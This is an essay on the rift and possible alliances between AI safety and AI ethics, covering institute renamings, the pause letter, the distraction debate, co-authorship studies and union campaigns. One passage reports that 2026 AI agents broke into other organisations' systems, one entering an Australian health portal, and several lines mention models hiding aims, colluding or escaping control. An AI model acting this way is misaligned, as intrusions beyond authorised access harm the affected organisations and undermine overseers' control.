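In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) count such cases as security. Drawing on more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and other organisations, they ranked areas of work by importance and cost-effectiveness. Research on how an AI system might attack the computers that run it ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. They also want the field to agree on its terminology. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and disclose that their recommendations could expand its market. RAND,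 a research organisation involved in the work, had independent reviewers check for this kind of bias.

A broad definition of security lets AI safety researchers at a security agency keep working on loss of control. It helps AI ethics less, because a problem such as a lender's biased system usually involves no attacker. Tewari and Hickok (2026), in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, warn that governments that confuse the two may deal with neither properly.

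### Britain chooses "security"

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

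Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. A statement published by UK Parliament similarly says the team had always had these priorities. But eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from the 2023 mandate, which ranged from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Nelson's complaint about the institute's narrow approach supports the ministers' account, since she made it almost a year before the renaming and had no reason to help them. The institute had apparently promised a broad programme but prioritised a narrower one.

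AI ethics researchers lost that promise. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was "deeply concerned" and could not tell whether the government had another plan for the harms its agency no longer focused on (The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Kyle (2025), writing to the chair of the Commons science committee, pointed to other work in the department, including a scheme that supports new ways to reduce bias. The scheme may produce useful tools, but it does not replace having a public institute test leading models for discrimination.

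AI safety advocates kept more of what they wanted. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* predicted that the institute would concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. In his letter, however, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". Loss of control therefore stayed on the institute's agenda, but only because the minister chose to include it. A later minister could drop it without contradicting the institute's new name.

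Child-protection groups gained government research on AI-made abuse images. The word "security" suits that problem because there is a criminal to catch. It is less suitable when a chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to self-harm, because the company may not have broken any criminal law and nobody has attacked the system.

There is little sign that companies captured the British institute. The announcement of its new name also included an agreement with Anthropic on AI in public services, but this does not show that Anthropic wanted the name changed. The effect was closer to that of a government making a separate deal with one of two allies, AI safety and AI ethics, except that neither had negotiated it. Ministers did something similar when they kept the Online Safety Bill's protections for children and dropped those for adults.

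### The US institute changes its name twice

On 3 June 2025 the US Department of Commerce announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) assigns the center to test models for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center would also be industry's main contact in the government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. The statement does not mention privacy or workforce skills, which were both in the old mandate.

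In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission". Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and competition. The announcement supports both readings. The center would still run many of the tests AI safety groups cared about, but it also had to oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered excessive.

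The word "demonstrable" could also cause trouble for AI safety groups, because a company can dispute whether anyone has demonstrated a risk of losing control of AI until something has gone badly wrong. The statement does mention "covert, malicious behavior", but only in foreign adversaries' systems.

This is closer to capture than the British change, though CAISI's predecessor could not force companies to submit to tests either. The announcement also doesn't show whether companies asked for the new mandate or the administration wanted it anyway.

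Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations," which partly supports Albergotti's warning about politics. A narrower definition might have given opponents less to attack, but the British government still removed "safety" from the name of an institute that Nelson already considered too narrow.

In September 2026 President Trump changed the government's vocabulary again, with an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

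Control of the center was also moving to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report in The Information, said the administration planned to transfer three senior officials there. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). Outsiders now have less chance to check decisions about what counts as a risk, whoever makes them. That is a loss for both AI safety and AI ethics, but the change gives more control to the president's staff, not necessarily to industry.

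AI safety researchers had long used "superintelligence" for the future systems they feared most. Trump then ordered US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Some agencies have kept saying "AI", and developers still typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). If Congress restricted "super intelligence", the law might cover every chatbot or only machines that do not yet exist.

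### From "safety" to "action" and "impact"

The word "safety" disappeared more gradually from the international summits. The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, which followed Britain's AI Safety Summit, left the word out of its name, but governments there still promised to cooperate on "AI safety science". France then held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit a year later.

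AI safety groups no longer have a summit series named after their subject, because "action" and then "impact" replaced "safety" in the title. The new names left more room for AI ethics, and the Paris summit produced a pact on open, inclusive and ethical AI. Britain refused to sign it, saying it lacked "practical clarity". The new names also left more room for growth and investment, as the term "sustainable development" had done.

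Others besides companies also had reason to want broader summits. Tewari and Hickok describe a February 2026 meeting where many participants, particularly from poorer countries, said that safety was primarily about harms already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation. They worried that attention to extreme future risks would hide these harms. They also objected that a few large AI companies had too much influence over which risks counted as acceptable. It is therefore hard to call the broadening of the summits simple capture, although companies may have benefited from it.

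The participants recommended practical cooperation on present harms without waiting for everyone to agree on a definition. Sunstein might have approved, but the proposal also gives present harms priority, and AI safety groups would want a different order.

In December 2025 the institutes' network dropped "safety" from its name too. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the network would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network's work as strengthening the science behind tests of AI. AI safety groups want much of this research, but the network's name no longer states what the research is for. A government that measures how well a model carries out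 cyberattacks could use the result to restrict the model, or to choose a model for its armed forces.

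## Can AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together?

AI ethics researchers have complained for years that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. British ministers' decision to take bias out of their AI institute's work but let it keep studying loss of control fitted that complaint. AI safety researchers reply that the most severe risks get too little attention, and that both groups need governments to oversee AI developers.

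### The pause letter and its critics

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to the text in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), the pause should be public and verifiable, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols.

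The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the costs and biases of large language models. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender, who co-wrote the paper, criticised the letter. Mitchell said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also thought the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Mitchell said that ignoring "active harms right now" was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

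Critics now call this the distraction argument. As Roytburg and Miller (2025) summarise it in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, talent, money and attention are limited, so focusing on unlikely catastrophes diverts them from people AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised groups. On this view, those people have to wait for justice until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* made a similar case in 2023, when they dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks".

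Ethics researchers also argue that the warnings make the companies' products look powerful. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses executives of "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how faulty and unreliable the systems are. Gebru thinks the same executives lobby for self-regulation so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws, and calls this regulatory capture. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) agrees that a warning about extinction can advertise a product's power. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out the harms of data centres and AI weapons, while technology executives get very rich.

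AI safety researchers think the danger is real and developers are not ready for it. David Krueger of the University of Montreal wants regulation and moratoriums, and says in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026) that "we just don't know how to build it safely". The argument has also reached the political left. On the day Lennard's article appeared in The Intercept, The Nation published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), in which Futrelle urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

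Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety group. In Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026), he admits that there are reasons to be cynical about the chief executives, but believes that their fears are sincere. That does not fully answer Gebru, because an executive can sincerely fear a technology and still profit from talking about its power. The policies a speaker asks for are better evidence of capture than the speaker's sincerity. Self-regulation would cost the companies little, while Krueger's moratorium would stop much of their business. The charge of capture therefore fits some of the companies' proposals better than AI safety researchers as a group, although some safety groups take money from the industry.

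### Do extinction warnings make people care less about present harm?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third another 4,800 Americans in June.

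Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table compares those who read about existential risks with the control group.

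| Rating | Experiment | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | +0.07 | No |
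| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not (*p* = 0.051) |
| | Third | +0.11 | No |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. Only one did, and it did not fall again in the third experiment, which was larger and designed partly to check the earlier results. People in every group of that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

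The results are much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey respondent can rate both risks nine out of ten, but a foundation cannot give the same million dollars to two projects, and a parliamentary committee with time for three hearings has to choose three subjects. The first two experiments also asked people to rank risks, which forces a choice, but the article's test of distraction relies on the separate ratings. Reading five headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of several years of news coverage.

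The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* nevertheless concludes from these experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones (University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

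A better test would follow grants, staff and hearings over several years, and would separate the effect of extinction warnings from other reasons for neglecting ethics. Ministers cited security and growth when they narrowed the British institute's remit, so its loss of bias research is weak evidence that fear of extinction displaced ethics work. Legislators can also mean something different from ethics researchers by "immediate" harm. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, but the near-term dangers listed there are cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. Legislators could therefore agree that extinction warnings are a distraction and still ignore researchers who study discrimination.

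### How separate are the two communities?

Roytburg and Miller examined whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and selected those that used any of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

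They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. Papers with a score of 1 counted as safety (2,874 papers), those with 0 as ethics (2,959), and those in between as mixed (609). The two fields were about the same size, and together they made up only about 6% of the papers at these conferences. Ethics might have grown faster without safety as a rival, but both were competing for researchers against a much larger field that worked on neither.

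Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, compared with roughly half if authors had chosen partners without regard to field. The share was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors. The three observed shares match a calculation with only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have left out mixed authors or assigned them to a side. Yet mixed authors made up 51% of the 4,564 people in the network. That percentage may exaggerate cooperation, since an author could be counted as mixed for using a single term from the other list.

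Roytburg and Miller also looked for the people who connect the two communities. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from a few prolific authors who connect the whole network. Only a small part is specific to the divide between safety and ethics.

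The distance between the communities is also modest. In the study, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when field labels were assigned at random. The figure for pairs of ethics researchers was only 15%, so ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. The study supports the view that people mostly write with colleagues from their own field, but it is weaker evidence of a deep split. It is also weak evidence about political alliances, because organisations can support the same bill without writing a paper together.

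### Shared problems and separate habits

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what AI safety and AI ethics researchers write about. The ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences, and the safety papers came from an earlier review and from 35 laboratories and other researchers. They used software to find common topics in the 3,555 papers, then labelled the risks and remedies each paper discussed.

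Some subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study algorithmic management of workers and data collection without consent, while safety researchers study AI systems that improve themselves or collude. But both study opaque systems, unreliable tests, poor records of training data, malicious use and weak governance, often for different reasons. For example, an ethics researcher may study opaque systems so that a rejected loan applicant can understand and challenge the decision, while a safety researcher may study them to find out whether a model is hiding its aims.

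Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by how they dealt with the other field. Their percentages imply the following numbers.

| Type of engagement | What the researchers do | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledge the other side but keep separate agendas | 24 | 48 | 72 |
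| Critical bridging | Set out disagreements and look for joint work | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| Disengagement | Do not discuss the other side's concerns in substance | | | 3,392 |

More than 95% of the papers therefore fall under disengagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this as refusal or withdrawal, which seems too strong for many of these papers. Someone who writes about image recognition in fog may have no reason to mention the other field. The sizes of the smaller groups are also uncertain, because a language model sorted the papers and its labels matched only fairly well with those of people who checked 272 of them. If it misplaced just 2% of the disengaged papers, another 68 would belong in the other three groups.

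The 163 papers that did engage rarely rejected a risk or remedy outright. Of the 1,254 positions that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded, 71% endorsed the risk or remedy, 26% qualified it and only about 1% contested it. In each field, about three-quarters of these papers questioned what evidence could justify a claim that a system is safe. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh regard this question as the best opportunity for joint work. They also want researchers to study how safeguards interfere with one another, since some methods of reducing toxic language have made models more biased against marginalised groups.

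Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 experts from both fields and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*, mainly to learn why so few researchers study AI's effects on people directly. Participants from different disciplines mostly agreed when they rated how serious several possible harms were. They considered biased decisions and human extinction both high risks, but thought biased decisions were more imminent. One interviewee said the two fields had different methods but "the mental structure is the same".

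This is encouraging for an alliance, but Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the fields together, so people who refuse to meet the other side would not have been there. Even among those who came, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than others did and put less value on research with human participants. One participant complained that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another that attempts to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year".

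Money may also influence what counts as good evidence. One researcher said a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another needed $300,000 for a single study of how people work with AI. If a joint programme gives every project the same small grant, it will favour technical work even if no one intends to exclude ethics.

### Facts, priorities and power

Some of the dispute is about facts, such as how likely extinction is and whether current systems are dangerously capable or mainly unreliable. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Gebru could reasonably answer that a survey of opinions is poor evidence about an event that has never happened.

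The two groups can often support the same measure despite such a disagreement. In 2026 AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems, and one from OpenAI entered the portal of Australia's public health insurance programme. Krueger thinks events like these are to be expected from systems that nobody knows how to control. Someone with Gebru's view could see a faulty product whose maker should be liable. Both could support a law that makes companies report such incidents, and the reports would give them better evidence about who is right.

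Disagreement over priorities is harder to avoid, because two people can accept the same facts and still differ over which harm to address first. Suppose a public institute has 100 testers. Each tester it assigns to look for discrimination is one fewer to check whether models help people make biological weapons. A law that makes each developer pay for independent tests of both would avoid most of that conflict. The two fields could support the law for different reasons, which is the kind of "incompletely theorized agreement" that Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed for them in 2021. The regulator would still have to decide which failures to pursue first.

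A joint measure can't avoid a disagreement over who should hold power, because every rule gives somebody authority. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone download and run it. Many safety researchers worry that criminals or terrorists will do so. Many ethics researchers worry more that a few companies will control AI if only they have the weights. A licence for the most powerful models might reduce the first danger and increase the second, and its wording can't hide who gets to issue it. Of the 15 themes that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared, who should hold power was the only one whose frequency differed significantly between confronting, coexisting and bridging papers.

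The two fields agree more often on whether companies should judge themselves than on other questions about power. Safety papers that seek common ground with ethics often call for audits independent of the firms, and ethics researchers have long wanted outside accountability. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that public oversight came up in 13 of the 38 such papers from safety and only one of the 21 bridging papers from ethics. It was more common in confrontational ethics papers, appearing in seven of 26. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the ethics researchers most interested in oversight are also among those most suspicious of AI safety. A serious proposal for audits would need to specify who appoints the auditors, who sees the results and who can stop a release, because these critics' support would depend on those details.

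### The case against forced unity

Roytburg and Miller want to combine the two fields into a "unified, resilient, and truly effective discipline". They recommend conferences with review panels drawn from both fields, and tests that measure both fairness and resistance to misuse. They also count broad support for the pause proposed in a 2023 letter as a sign of common ground, although three of the researchers who wrote Stochastic Parrots had criticised the letter.

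Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two fields to cooperate on particular problems but warn against going much further. They think some disagreements reflect real differences in values that a healthy field should preserve, and that trying to bridge them could create a "false consensus". Bridging could also weaken proposals for governing AI. If the fields merged and had to recommend one policy on publishing model weights, legislators might never hear the case against it. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees similarly thought that fields should not "flatten their differences completely" but could approach them in a more structured way.

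Confrontation can be useful too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that it can reveal whose evidence people treat as authoritative and who gets to decide what counts as "real" safety. Mitchell did some of this when replying to the pause letter, by asking whose priorities it served. But confrontation, especially personal attacks on social media, can also drive away newcomers and people with mixed or uncertain views, who might otherwise have done the joint work.

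Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that one community may use the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing its own work. AI safety groups have a practical reason to do this. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not lastingly mobilised the public, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A safety group could therefore talk about present harms to win support and still spend its whole budget on preventing extinction. Ethics researchers can check for this by asking how many of the group's staff work on the harms it publicises, and whether the group would oppose a bill that dealt only with extinction.

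Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, which they think may be one of the main causes of confrontation. A shared research problem may not bring the two groups together if an AI company pays for the project, because ethics researchers who accuse that company of capture would have good reason to stay away.

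## Where do unions and AI safety groups agree, and where do their interests part?

Unions judge AI policy mainly by how it affects their members, whose situations differ widely. An AI system may copy an actor's voice, overrule a nurse or replace a truck driver, while the data centre that runs it gives an electrician work. A union can therefore support AI safety groups on one policy and oppose them on another.

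### What unions ask for

Unions want to bargain over AI before employers introduce it. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over how studios would use AI, and the writers' new contract bars studios from requiring them to use it. Unions also want limits on surveillance and on software that manages people, and performers want control over digital copies of their faces and voices. Many unions want to stop employers from replacing their members outright. The Teamsters, who represent drivers, want every robotaxi and autonomous truck to carry a human "safety operator" (Bomey 2026, *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*).

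| Union demand | Nearest AI safety measure | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Developers answer for harm their systems cause | Liability for severe harm | Strong |
| No retaliation against workers who question an AI system | Whistleblower protection for AI companies' staff | Strong |
| Employers disclose how they use AI | Developers disclose safety plans and incidents | Partial |
| A person decides on firing or medical treatment | People can correct or shut down a model | Partial |
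| Bargaining before AI arrives at work | None | Little |
| Limits on workplace surveillance | None | Little |
| Consent to digital replicas | None | Little |
| Protection from replacement | Slower development of advanced AI | Depends on what slows down |

One example of the overlap on liability and retaliation is AB 2575, a California bill the legislature sent to Governor Gavin Newsom in 2026. National Nurses United (2026) said the bill would protect health workers from retaliation and stop AI developers from blaming nurses for their systems' mistakes. Engineers who report dangerous models need similar protection from their employers, so unions and AI safety groups could ask for a single law that covers both kinds of worker.

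"Human control" is more ambiguous. To a nurse it means a clinician can overrule the software, while AI safety researchers usually mean that people can stop a model that acts against their wishes. Suppose a warehouse lets an AI system choose whom to fire. The workers would benefit from a law requiring a manager to review each firing, but not from one requiring the developer to have an off switch. The review requirement, however, would not stop a model that had escaped its developer's control.

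The Teamsters use the shared word "safety" when they call for a human "safety operator" in self-driving trucks, a rule that would also protect jobs. Companies that make self-driving vehicles reply that human drivers kill and injure too many people. If driverless trucks crash less often, the road safety argument for the rule will fail, but drivers will still lose their jobs. AI safety groups would then have little reason of their own to support the rule.

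### From Bletchley to Hollywood

In October 2023, days before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the summit had "marginalised" the workers and communities AI affected most. Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) coordinated the letter with Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists the AFL-CIO and the main European and international union confederations among the signatories.

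The signatories objected to "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers also wanted to shape the rules, and pointed to people who were already losing their jobs to algorithmic decisions. But they also claimed the word "safe" for their own programme, and argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". The TUC's Kate Bell also complained that the government had denied unions proper representation, so inviting more union representatives might have softened their opposition even with the same agenda.

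Less than a year later, several unions supported a bill about the kind of risk the letter had called remote. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to give the state attorney general their plans for preventing catastrophes, and to be able to shut down models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm (its Action Fund), the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that also wanted public computing power for researchers. Their *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) lists unions of service workers, food workers, ironworkers and actors among the bill's supporters, along with the AFL-CIO's California federation.

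The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, is the most revealing case because its leaders kept supporting their allies after getting what they wanted. In September 2024 Newsom signed two bills that the union wanted. SAG-AFTRA explains that one requires performers' informed consent before anyone uses their digital replicas, and the other protects the likenesses of dead performers. Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024) reports that a week later the union's leaders joined more than 125 people from the entertainment industry in thanking Newsom for those laws and asking him to sign SB 1047 too. But this was an easy test of loyalty, since Newsom could not withdraw the bills he had already signed. An offer that depended on the union's silence about SB 1047 would have been harder to refuse.

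Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 disagreed about what the actors' help meant. According to a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which favoured the bill, the union's own letter made it sound willing to back almost any law against AI, though the later letter showed more interest in catastrophic risk. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom the post quotes, said some of the actors supported the bill even though they dismissed catastrophic risk. He warned that allying with unions could turn AI safety into a general "anti-AI" movement.

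If Ball was right about the actors, they and the AI safety groups had an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning they supported the same bill for different reasons, which is a normal way to pass a law. They might split over the next bill, because one ally wants less AI and the other wants safer AI. Ball's description fits organised labour as a whole less well. The Iron Workers supported SB 1047 in 2024 and two years later joined OpenAI in a campaign to build data centres. Those positions are consistent, because a rule about testing models need not prevent the construction of data centres.

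Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports his objection that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions or in high-risk settings. Unions wanted to regulate those uses, but in 2025 Newsom also vetoed a union-backed bill that would have regulated one of them.

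The campaign for SB 1047 may still have improved relations between AI safety groups and the left. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, which made it harder to accuse its supporters of working for large AI companies. Astral Codex Ten noted sympathetic coverage in two socialist magazines and suggested socialists might now accept AI safety advocates as allies of convenience.

### Separate victories in 2025 and 2026

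In July 2025 unions, privacy groups and others called for a People's AI Action Plan to counter the Trump administration's AI plan. The AI Now Institute, which signed, lists the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Writers Guild of America East among the other signatories. Like the signatories of the Bletchley letter, they defined themselves partly by opposition to the technology industry's influence, and it is easier to agree on that opposition than on a detailed bill. Some unions later signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

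Unions also pursued more specific state laws. The AFL-CIO set up a task force in July 2025 to work with state lawmakers, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the Teamsters were backing a safety-operator bill in Massachusetts. In California, SB 7 would have required human oversight when software disciplined or fired workers. A joint letter that EFF (2025) published asked Governor Newsom to sign the bill, but he refused.

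Days before that letter, Newsom had signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires the biggest AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to KQED's report on Anthropic's endorsement of the bill. In 2024 Newsom had signed the performers' bills and vetoed SB 1047, which AI safety groups supported. In 2025 the outcomes were roughly reversed. Neither group gained at the other's expense, so this was a milder division than if the allies had struck separate deals. But the sequence shows that a governor can satisfy one ally at a time.

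Unions had their best year in 2026. On 30 September Newsom signed a revised version of the firing bill, SB 947, which requires human oversight and corroborating evidence before an employer acts on an AI system's recommendation to discipline or fire someone. California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists other new laws that ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, prohibit employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, and require more information about layoffs that AI causes. Licensed health professionals must still make the decisions in clinical care, and California State University may not replace its teaching staff with AI. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) adds that Newsom had signed a law that month requiring chatbot risk assessments before release.

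Annette Bernhardt, who studies workplace technology at the University of California, Berkeley, called the package a breakthrough but said much remained to be done (Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). The laws do almost nothing about catastrophic risk, just as the law the actors had campaigned for did little for actors. A fair test of AI safety groups' alliance with unions is therefore whether they will spend time and money on such bills.

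AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* describes protections for workers' jobs and rights as "AI Safety Guardrails". In June 2026 the federation's convention passed a resolution calling for intellectual property protections and for disclosure when employers use AI in hiring. It also demanded that companies build data centres with union labour and pay their share of energy and water costs. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, thought the resolution did not go far enough (Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026)).

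### Who gains from data centres?

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to stop data centre construction until Congress passed laws to make AI safe and share the wealth it produces (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The bill divided the unions, although it might have united them with AI safety groups.

About half a dozen union leaders stood beside Sanders at an event in April, but Bloomberg Law found that only two of them explicitly supported a slowdown. National Nurses United endorsed the bill. Nelson said "we got to slow down", though the flight attendants' union had not formally endorsed the bill by June. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) asked all of its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, wanted guardrails but did not think a moratorium was the way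 to get them, according to The Real News Network.

On 28 September, unions representing electricians, plumbers, sheet metal workers, insulators and ironworkers launched the American Infrastructure Alliance with OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and its data centre operator, QTS. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the alliance hopes to prevent moratoriums by agreeing on standards with officials in seven states. The alliance's 20 members want large users to pay their own electricity costs, and companies to make enforceable commitments on costs, water and community benefits, according to *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails* (Gerber, 2026).

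These standards would cover the building and its supplies, but not the effects of the AI inside on workers or anyone else. The alliance could get a town a fair price for electricity without protecting any of its office jobs. Union support also gives companies credibility. Mike Monroe, chief of staff of North America's Building Trades Unions, told Bloomberg Law that "it's helpful to have us in the room" when companies deal with a community.

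This looks like capture, but the building trades would probably want the construction work anyway. Still, E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* reports that union opposition helped defeat bills to regulate data centres in Illinois and Pennsylvania. If unions resist ordinary regulation as well as bans, their support for "guardrails" deserves more suspicion. How much more depends on the bills' details, because a union may reasonably reject a rule that would send a project to another state.

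The opposing campaign had also won a lot by October.

| Place | State of the campaign in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Congress | A bill for a national pause, unlikely to advance |
| New York | The first statewide moratorium, by executive order in July |
| Texas | The governor halted approvals in August |
| Pennsylvania | The governor ordered tighter rules in August |
| Indiana | At least 24 counties with moratoriums and three with bans |

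In an Indiana survey that the alliance paid for, nearly three-quarters of residents opposed new data centres and 19% supported them. Its polling in Ohio found similar opposition, which reversed when developers promised low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. That reversal is little evidence of how residents would feel if developers broke their promises. In October, 185 community, labour and environmental groups opposed a federal bill that they said would speed up data centre construction (Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill's Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026)).

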